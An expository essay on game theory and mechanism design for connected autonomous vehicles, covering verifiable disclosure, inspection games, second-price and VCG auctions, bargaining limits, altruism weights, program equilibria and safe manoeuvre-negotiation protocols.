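In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that people may reveal private information even if nobody forces them to. Their result applies when claims can be proved, so that a person can stay silent but can't lie. For example, when sellers can prove how good a product is, buyers assume that a seller who offers no proof has something to hide.

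Suppose car A is heading for an obstacle and needs 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 metres of room from car B, each equally likely. A always tries to get as much room as it can, while B tries to give only what A needs. If A can't prove anything about its need, B can't learn anything from A's requests, so it moves one metre, the average need.

If cars can prove how much room they need, those that need 1.5 or 2 metres do so. B can then infer that a silent car needs at most one metre, and half a metre on average, so it gives silent cars only half a metre. Cars that need a metre therefore prove it too. The average need among the remaining silent cars falls to 0.25 metres, so those that need half a metre also have a reason to prove it. In the end, only cars that need no room stay silent. Economists call this *unravelling*.

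It depends on B knowing that a silent car could have sent proof. Suppose one car in five can't, because it has no V2V unit or a lorry is blocking its signal. These cars need one metre on average. If the equipped cars that need 0 or 0.5 metres also stay silent, the average need among all silent cars is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.25}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54 \text{ metres}$$

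B therefore gives every silent car 0.54 metres. A car that needs half a metre gets slightly more by staying silent, as unequipped cars do, than by proving its need, so the unravelling stops there. An unequipped car that needs two metres also gets 0.54 metres. Random packet loss alone would matter less, since a car can resend its proof a tenth of a second later.

Proving a need may also create liability or reduce privacy, so a car might stay silent even if it had one. The biggest obstacle is that most of the relevant facts can't be proved.

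### Justifying a claim of urgency

In *Privacy-Preserving Intersection Management for Autonomous Vehicles*, Kökciyan, Erdogan and colleagues propose a junction where cars bid with information instead of money. A car can disclose its type and age, the purpose of its journey and the driver's age group. A trusted intersection manager converts these facts into a priority score, and the car with the higher score goes first. Withheld facts add nothing to the score, so a car that reveals nothing loses to any car that reveals something.

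In their example, a taxi on a work trip meets a car on the way to school. If both disclose everything, the taxi wins by 0.925 to 0.875. If each withholds the facts it considers most private, two for the taxi and one for the car, the car wins by 0.675 to 0.425. Both can protect their privacy further by disclosing one fact at a time and stopping when they can't beat the current score. The car then wins after disclosing two facts, and the taxi discloses only one.

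Kökciyan and colleagues tested this on British records of 4,563 two-vehicle junction accidents, and gave each fact a random privacy value. Cars willing to share facts valued at up to 0.8 exposed on average 58 per cent of their private information, by value, when they bid in steps and 69 per cent when they disclosed all such facts at once, though the same cars won with both methods.

The manager calculates the scores because cars might exaggerate their own. But it can't check what the cars tell it, so a car could still lie about its errand, as the robots in *GameChat* could. Bidding in steps also takes several rounds of messages, which is fine at a junction but not in a near-crash.

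### Inspecting some of the claims

An authority that can't check every claim could inspect a few and fine the liars. *Signaling Game-based Misbehavior Inspection in V2I-enabled Highway Operations* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2018) models this for a motorway with priority lanes. Each car reports its class to a roadside unit, and a low-priority car can save time by misreporting its class. The operator sees only the report and must pay for an inspection to learn the car's true class.

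In their example, 2,400 vehicles an hour use the road and 30 per cent of them pay for priority. An hour is worth $50 to a traveller, tampering with the report costs 50 cents a trip, an inspection costs $5 and the fine is $100. At the equilibrium, 2.15 per cent of low-priority cars misreport their class, and the operator inspects 0.34 per cent of the cars in the priority lanes. (The paper's own formulas give about 2.26 and 0.31 per cent.)

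An inspection costs a twentieth of the fine, so the operator gains by inspecting only if more than one priority-lane car in twenty is cheating. If fewer cheat, it stops inspecting, and cheating becomes more attractive. If more cheat, it inspects every car. The two sides reach an equilibrium when exactly one car in twenty is cheating and the time a cheater saves is worth as much as the cost of tampering plus the expected fine.

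A higher fine therefore can't eliminate cheating. By the same formulas, a $200 fine would cut the share of low-priority cars that cheat to about 1.1 per cent. Cheating disappears only if tampering costs more than the value of the time it could save. That value is $2.35 in the paper, but about $2.45 by its formulas.

These results depend on an operator that cares only about its fines and inspection costs. If it also cared about honest travellers, and promised to inspect 2 per cent of priority-lane cars even when nobody was cheating, low-priority cars would have no reason to cheat, because the expected fine of $2 plus the 50-cent cost of tampering would be more than the gain.

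Inspections could also deter the false claim "I cannot brake", because investigators can examine the car's data afterwards. In the earlier example, that lie saved 9 points of harm. If investigators checked one claim in 300 and always found the truth, the penalty would have to exceed 2,700 points, or 27 times the harm from a crash. Near-crashes are rare enough that investigators could probably check a much larger share of claims.

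### Is there time to check?

In the near-crash with 1.5 seconds to impact, about half a second was left for messages. The times below assume ten messages a second.

| Check or response | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Is the claimed position within radio range? | One message |
| Do two consecutive messages agree? | 0.1 seconds |
| Does a series of five messages look plausible? | 0.4 seconds |
| Exclude a misbehaving car, in the *CATS* simulations | Just under 58 seconds on average |
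| Update a revocation list, with one connection a day | Up to 24 hours |

The physical tests are fast enough, especially because a car will often have received messages from its neighbour for some time before the emergency and can immediately compare each new message with the earlier ones. It can't do this if the neighbour has just come into range or changed its pseudonym. Most VeReMi tests also used one message a second, and at that rate a series of five takes four seconds.

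A car that detects a false message still has to decide what to do. Ghiro and colleagues propose a procedure for safely breaking up a platoon, a group of cars driving close together under shared control, when one member's messages seem false. Two cars that have already begun a joint swerve may not have time for a similar procedure.

A threatened car can check a neighbour's announced swerve once the neighbour begins to move sideways. At a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the neighbour moves 18 centimetres in 0.3 seconds and half a metre in 0.5 seconds, which radar or a camera might detect. But if the threatened car spends half a second exchanging messages and another half watching its neighbour, it has only half a second left for its own swerve. It will have moved half a metre sideways when it reaches the obstacle, instead of the two metres it needed.

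## Can payments, rules or binding commitments make cooperation the best choice?

A car in danger of crashing would not need to spend time watching its neighbour if the neighbour's company had nothing to gain by breaking its promises. Companies and governments could try to remove that incentive with payments, liability for other people's injuries, or commitments that one car can check in another's software.

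### An auction in which lying does not pay

Suppose only one of two cars, A and B, can take a gap in traffic. The gap would spare A 8 points of harm and B 3 points. Each car broadcasts a bid, and the higher bidder takes the gap. The winner's company later pays the road operator the *other* car's bid, at an agreed sum of money per point. This is a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. If both cars bid honestly, A wins, pays 3 points and comes out 5 points ahead. The table shows A's net gain from an honest bid and from two dishonest ones.

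| B's bid | A bids 8 (honest) | A bids 2 | A bids 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

A's bid determines whether A wins the gap, but B's bid sets the price A pays. If A bids less than the gap is worth to it, it may lose a gap worth more than the price. If A bids more, it may win a gap worth less than the price. An honest bid is therefore at least as good as any other, whatever B does, which makes the auction strategy-proof.

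This works only if the money goes to someone other than B. If A paid B, and B guessed that A would bid about 8, B could bid 7 and collect 7 points instead of 3.

The auction is fast enough for a near-crash, since each car sends one message and the companies can settle the payments later. If B's bid doesn't arrive, A can treat the auction as lost and brake. Human drivers can't bid in 1.5 seconds, so a networked car would have to treat them as already owning the gap. Money is also an awkward measure of harm, because a company with richer customers could bid more per point, and people in cheaper cars would end up giving way more often.

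### Priority at junctions

Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments*, tried to obtain honest reports without payments. In their model, two cars each tell a roadside unit when they would like to cross a junction, and the car that requests the earlier crossing time goes first. Suppose both want to cross in 10 seconds and crossing takes 2 seconds. If both are honest, a coin toss decides which crosses at 10 seconds and which at about 12. Either could do better by asking for 9.9 seconds, because it would go first and be only a tenth of a second early. The other could then ask for 9.8, and so on until both ask for 9. The first car then crosses a second early and the other about a second late, so neither gains by asking for an earlier time.

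The proposed mechanism does this undercutting on the cars' behalf. Each car reports its earliest possible time and its preferred time. The mechanism then works out which requests two selfish cars would end up making, and submits them. If several pairs of requests are equilibria, it picks the pair that is best for the two cars together.

A car can gain by lying under the formulas of Sayin and colleagues, although they call the mechanism strategy-proof. Suppose A prefers to cross at 10 seconds and B at 11, both could arrive much earlier, and the system works in steps of a tenth of a second. If A is honest, it crosses at 9.5 seconds and B at 11.6. If A claims to prefer 10.8, it crosses at 9.9, much closer to 10, and B crosses at 12. A gains because its lie also changes the request that the system submits for B, whereas a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains when B's request stays the same.

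In *Pay for intersection priority* (Lin and Jabari, 2020), cars buy and sell their places in the crossing order. Each car reports how much its time is worth. A controller looks for the order that gives the greatest total value of time saved, and the cars that gain time pay the cars that lose it. By the paper's formulas, the payment is a quarter of the sum of the payers' gain and the sellers' loss. If a new order saves one group 30 cents' worth of time and costs the other 10 cents' worth, the payment is 10 cents. If it saves only 20 cents' worth, the payment is 7.5 cents, so the sellers don't recover their whole loss. They still do better on average than they would without a deal, because the model assumes that a coin toss would then decide between the old order and the new one.

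A car that knew it was going to sell could raise the payment by overstating the value of its time, so this scheme isn't strictly strategy-proof either. But a car usually can't tell in advance whether it will be buying or selling. In simulations where only one car lied, the liar tended to lose money. When Lin and Jabari removed the payments, exaggerating always benefited the liar. They also simulated a car that stopped at the junction just to collect payments. It ended up worse off in every scenario, because traffic built up behind it, its side of the junction won priority more often, and it then had to pay like any other car.

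In these simulations, the average driver did better than with a second-price auction, in which the money goes to an operator. The benefits shrank considerably when fewer cars took part.

Newer schemes have not removed the need for payments. In *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles* (2025), groups of traffic signals compete for green time using bids from approaching vehicles, but the scheme assumes that each user's value of time is known. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) changes the timestamps that determine when cars may use a junction, to influence drivers' route choices over many journeys. The effects on individual cars average out only over time, so it offers little help in a single encounter. *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (Sakai, 2026) studies an operator that assigns vehicles times to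 pass a bottleneck after each has picked a preferred slot. Without a toll, vehicles have an incentive to pick the wrong slot, however narrow the slots are.

### Auctions for getting out of the way

An auction can also divide the work of avoiding a collision. Corbin, Li and Rogers (2026), in *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences*, had robots bid for "avoidance credit" whenever their planned movements would bring them too close together. When two robots meet, one with 70 per cent of the credit does 30 per cent of the avoiding. Each robot pays for the credit its bid takes from the others, valued at their bids. Honest bidding is then the best strategy, as in the auction for the gap.

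The researchers tested this on four small laboratory robots moving at 10 centimetres a second. One robot was on course to meet each of the other three in turn, and its program made credit eight times as valuable to it after every encounter. It won 50 per cent of the credit in the first encounter, 71 per cent in the second and 92 per cent in the third. Over the whole run it turned about 35 per cent less than it did with a conventional controller, while the total turning by all four robots hardly changed. The robots kept a safe distance under both systems.

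Two limitations would matter a great deal for cars. The robots revise their bids repeatedly until no robot changes its bid, and Corbin and colleagues don't report how long this takes. Their method also doesn't ensure that each robot is physically able to do its share, which they leave to future work. A car on ice could lose the auction and have to do most of the swerving, even though it can't.

For larger groups, economists have a general version of the second-price auction, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Each participant pays for the harm that its presence causes the rest:

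$$\text{payment} = \text{others' total cost with it present} - \text{others' lowest total cost without it}$$

If a car's presence raises the other cars' total cost from 2 to 5, that car pays 3. This payment rule makes honesty each car's best choice, as long as the planner finds the plan with the lowest total cost.

Chakrabarti and Dixit (2026), in *Paying for Space*, found this condition hard to meet. They applied the mechanism to simulated aircraft sharing a landing corridor. Finding the best plan was so difficult that they used an approximation. They ran 70 trials in which one of three aircraft exaggerated its costs a hundredfold. On average, the aircraft gained from lying only when there were no payments, but in some trials it gained even with payments. Chakrabarti and Dixit therefore call their method "incentive-aware" rather than strategy-proof.

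The central calculation took 147 seconds for three aircraft and 924 seconds for five. For three aircraft, the planner must solve 17 optimisation problems, but 12 of them only determine the payments and could wait until afterwards. The other five would still take far longer than the half-second that a near-crash leaves for communication.

### Why fair bargains can fail

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on what two parties can achieve by bargaining on their own. Suppose car A wants to buy room from car B in the next lane. Only A knows how much harm the room would spare it, and only B knows how much harm it would suffer by moving over. If either amount could be the larger one, no bargaining scheme can meet all four of the following conditions.

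- B makes room whenever this spares A more harm than it causes B.
- Neither car gains by misreporting.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else has to put money in.

For example, suppose A's benefit from B making room and B's cost of doing so are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 points. Both will be honest if A pays B's stated cost and B receives A's stated benefit. But B then receives more than A pays, and somebody has to cover the difference, which averages 1.67 points per encounter. Without a subsidy, even under the best possible scheme, B makes room only when A's benefit exceeds B's cost by at least 2.5 points, so B doesn't move if the room is worth 6 points to A and would cost B 5. B makes room in 28 per cent of encounters instead of 50, and the average gain falls from 1.67 points to 1.41.

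The limit matters less in near-crashes where cooperation is most valuable. If B never loses more than 2 points by moving over and this always saves A at least 5, a fixed payment of 3 from A to B leaves both better off. Neither car has to reveal anything, and the companies can agree on the payment years in advance. The limit may also disappear if neither car starts with a right to the space. In 1987 Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed that efficient bargaining is possible when the parties begin with roughly equal shares, as two cars do at a junction where a coin toss would otherwise decide who goes first.

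In *A Framework for Self-Enforced Optimal Interaction Between Connected Vehicles*, Stryszowski, Longo and colleagues designed deals of this kind for ordinary driving. A car behind a slower one asks for the slower car's preferences and works out whether to overtake it or pay it to speed up. It then makes an offer, which the slower car accepts or rejects. The negotiation takes four messages, or 0.4 seconds at ten messages a second. But they assume that no message is lost and that the cars state their preferences honestly, so the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified does not arise.

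### Making a car count other people's harm

Payments would be unnecessary if each car's software cared enough about the people in other cars. Suppose each car adds *w* times the other car's harm to its own. In the first harm table, each car suffers 2 if both give way and 8 if both hold course, while a car that gives way alone suffers 10 and the other suffers 1. If B gives way, A should do the same when

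$$2 + 2w < 1 + 10w, \quad\text{or}\quad w > \tfrac{1}{8}$$

If B holds course, A should still give way when

$$10 + w < 8 + 8w, \quad\text{or}\quad w > \tfrac{2}{7}$$

So once *w* is above 2/7, or about 0.29, giving way is the dominant strategy. Between 1/8 and 2/7 the cars are in an assurance game, where giving way is a car's best choice only if the other car also gives way. Cooperation therefore doesn't require a car to give strangers as much weight as its own passengers. A mandatory ethics setting that minimised total harm would be much stricter, since it would set *w* to 1.

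The threshold depends on the encounter. A car that could spare a neighbour 8 points of harm by accepting 1 needs a *w* above 1/8. In the example with the deer, the neighbour accepts 1 point to spare the threatened car 2, so it needs a *w* above 1/2.

Liability can have a similar effect even on an entirely selfish company. Suppose a car that holds course must pay a share *s* of the harm suffered by a car that gives way. If the other car gives way, a car that holds course loses 1 + 10*s*, which is more than the 2 it would lose by giving way too if *s* is above 1/10. If the other car holds course, a car that gives way loses 10 − 10*s* after compensation, which is less than the 8 it would lose by holding course too if *s* is above 1/5. Giving way is therefore dominant when *s* is above 1/5.

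This threshold is lower than 2/7 because the compensation goes to the car that gave way. But money can't compensate somebody who has been killed. If the victims get no real benefit from it, liability removes only the greed and leaves the cars in an assurance game. Courts must also be able to establish which car held course. If they can do so in only half of all cases, the share has to be twice as high. And if an insurer pays and charges the same premium whatever the software does, the company has no reason to change the software.

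Ordinary liability law deals mainly with harm that a driver causes. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, people generally have no duty to rescue strangers. If one car hits a deer while the car beside it stays in its lane, the second car's owner would normally owe nothing, so a government that wanted that car to move over would have to create a new duty.

Concern for others has some practical advantages in a near-crash. It takes no messages and no time, and it works when the other driver is human. But it is expensive for the companies that adopt it first. If a share *x* of cars have a *w* slightly above 2/7 and the rest have none, the average harm per encounter is

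$$\text{caring car:}\quad 2x + 10(1-x) = 10 - 8x$$

$$\text{selfish car:}\quad 1x + 8(1-x) = 8 - 7x$$

When half the cars are caring, occupants of caring cars suffer 6 points on average and occupants of selfish cars suffer 4.5. Once more than a quarter of cars are caring, even the occupants of caring cars are better off than if every car were selfish. But a company always does better for its own customers by setting *w* to zero, so companies face the same dilemma as owners choosing ethics settings. They would probably need a legal minimum for *w* to escape it.

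Some researchers build concern for others into a car's controls using *social value orientation*, a measure from psychology. It is an angle that runs from 0 degrees for a purely selfish person to 90 degrees for a purely altruistic one. The usual formula multiplies a person's own outcome by the cosine of the angle and the other person's by the sine, then adds the two. The weight *w* is the tangent of the angle, so a weight of 2/7 corresponds to about 16 degrees.

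*A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Le and Malikopoulos, 2022) used the idea in simulations of an automated car merging with a human driver. The cosine of each driver's angle weights that driver's own speed and comfort, and the sine weights a shared penalty for getting too close. The automated car estimates the human's angle from recent driving and subtracts it from 90 degrees to get its own. If it estimates the human's angle at 20 degrees, it sets its own to 70 and lets the human go first.

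This should prevent two pushy drivers from entering the same gap, but it also rewards pushy driving. It is the opposite of tit-for-tat, since the car becomes more generous the more selfish the other driver appears. A rival company could exploit it by programming its cars to drive aggressively when approaching a merge. The system also needs time to observe the other driver, and Le and Malikopoulos assume that a coordinator relays that driver's movements without errors or delays.

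### Programs that read each other

A car could avoid being exploited by giving way only to cars that were bound to do the same. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, so each car's commitment has to depend on what the other has committed to.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could work if each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program. Company A might submit the following one:

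*If the other car's program is identical to this one, give way. Otherwise, hold course.*

If company B submits the same program, both cars give way and suffer 2. If it submits anything else, A's car holds course, and B's car suffers at least 8. Neither company can gain by switching to another program, so the two identical programs are an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a *program equilibrium*. This outcome is possible even if the two cars will never meet again. Two programs that always hold course are also an equilibrium, so the companies still have to settle on the better equilibrium.

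If the program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, a single extra space would end cooperation. Rival companies don't have identical driving systems, but they could share a small module that makes only this decision. Caspar Oesterheld proposed another solution in 2019: a program that gives way with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs cooperate even if their text differs. If the probability is one in ten, however, a car must run ten nested simulations on average. At the 100 milliseconds that Wartnaby and Bellan's software needed per calculation, this would take a second, so the companies would have to compare their programs before the cars met.

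Human drivers create a more serious problem because they have no program to read, so a car running Tennenholtz's program would hold course against all of them. In a high-speed game of chicken, this could kill people in both cars. The program would need an exception for human drivers, and a selfish company could then make its cars pose as human-driven.

Lost messages do less damage. If each car independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing to receive the other's program, and holds course when this happens, the average harm rises only from 2 to about 2.35.

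### Proving what software a car is running

A car can't rely on a program it has read unless that program actually controls the other car. A security chip in the other car could record a digital fingerprint of its software at startup. When the first car sends a random number, the chip signs the number together with the fingerprint, so the other car can't reuse an old answer. The first car then checks the fingerprint against a list of approved versions. V2V certificates don't provide this proof because they don't cover the software that steers the car.

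Cars should have enough time for the exchange if they start it as soon as they come within radio range. Two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 30 m/s with a radio that reaches 800 metres, have about 13 seconds before they meet. A car that appears from behind a lorry may have almost no time.

A fingerprint also doesn't show how the software behaves. Somebody has to examine the approved software and every update to it, which is difficult if a neural network makes the decisions. Trial runs alone aren't enough, because software can behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen's diesel software did. The examiner must also make sure that no second computer in the car can overrule the approved software. Companies are unlikely to show all this to their rivals, but they might show it to an independent inspector.

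A car could use similar proof to share private information. Suppose A cannot brake, and both cars will suffer 100 points of harm unless B gives way. A could prove that it cannot brake by sending its braking log, and B would then give way, leaving A with 1 point of harm and B with 10. But the log also reveals how A's software reacts when other cars push in. Rival companies could use this at merges for months, causing 120 points of harm in total to customers of A's company. If the company counted only harm to its own customers, it would keep the log secret and accept the crash, because sharing the log would lead to 121 points of harm instead of 100.

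Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed *conditional disclosure* in 2023 for conflicts like this one. A's program sends the log only if B's program is committed to using it for this one decision and then deleting it. A can then disclose the log safely, and both cars avoid the crash. They showed that such commitments can make efficient outcomes possible even when the players start with private information. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* points out that the method requires players to reveal their source code, which may be impractical. Conditional disclosure also doesn't ensure that the log is accurate, so the security chip would have to sign the braking data too.

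### Agreeing on the rules before the emergency

Engineers have mostly taken the simpler approach of giving every car the same rules for negotiating a manoeuvre and proving that the rules are safe. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller, 2019) starts from ordinary traffic law. Before turning left across oncoming traffic, a car requests permission from every car with priority over it. A car that grants the request gives up its priority until the turn is finished.

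In an earlier version of the protocol, permission to turn expired after a fixed time. If the turning car stalled in the junction, the others could regain their priority and hit it. Casimiro and colleagues replaced the timer with a message that the turning car sends once it has left the junction. If this message is lost, the waiting cars can work out from position data that the junction is clear. The researchers proved the protocol correct and found fewer dangerous situations and collisions in simulations, but they tested only left turns. They acknowledge that malicious drivers could abuse the protocol. It also gives a selfish car no reason to grant a request, although a refused car is no worse off than under normal traffic rules.

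Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou (2017), in *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections*, designed a protocol to cope with lost messages. Two cars approaching a junction each announce their expected arrival time. The car due to arrive first has priority, and the other waits until it receives a message that the junction is free. If a car doesn't receive the messages it expects, it brakes so that it can stop before the point where their paths cross. The protocol can handle any finite number of lost messages, and in calculations based on real data, even long runs of losses delayed the cars only slightly. A selfish car could announce a falsely early arrival time to gain priority, although the other car's radar might detect the lie.

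The guarantee holds only while the cars can still stop, and in a near-crash they may not be able to. Under the formula used by Savic and colleagues, a car travelling at 15 m/s and 1.5 seconds from the crossing point brakes at 10 m/s², which is twice what it needs to stop in time and about as hard as a car can brake. At 30 m/s the formula gives 20 m/s², which is impossible.

A protocol for joint swerves therefore has to be safe even if neither car can stop and a message gets lost. More confirmations can't remove the uncertainty, because the car that sends the last one can't tell whether it arrived, so safety depends on what each car does in the meantime. In the example with the deer, the neighbour should move over as soon as it agrees, and the threatened car should swerve only after it receives that answer. If the answer is lost, the neighbour leaves the road unnecessarily and the threatened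 car hits the deer, for a total harm of 3. If the threatened car swerved without waiting and the neighbour had never received the request, the two cars would collide, for a total harm of 6.
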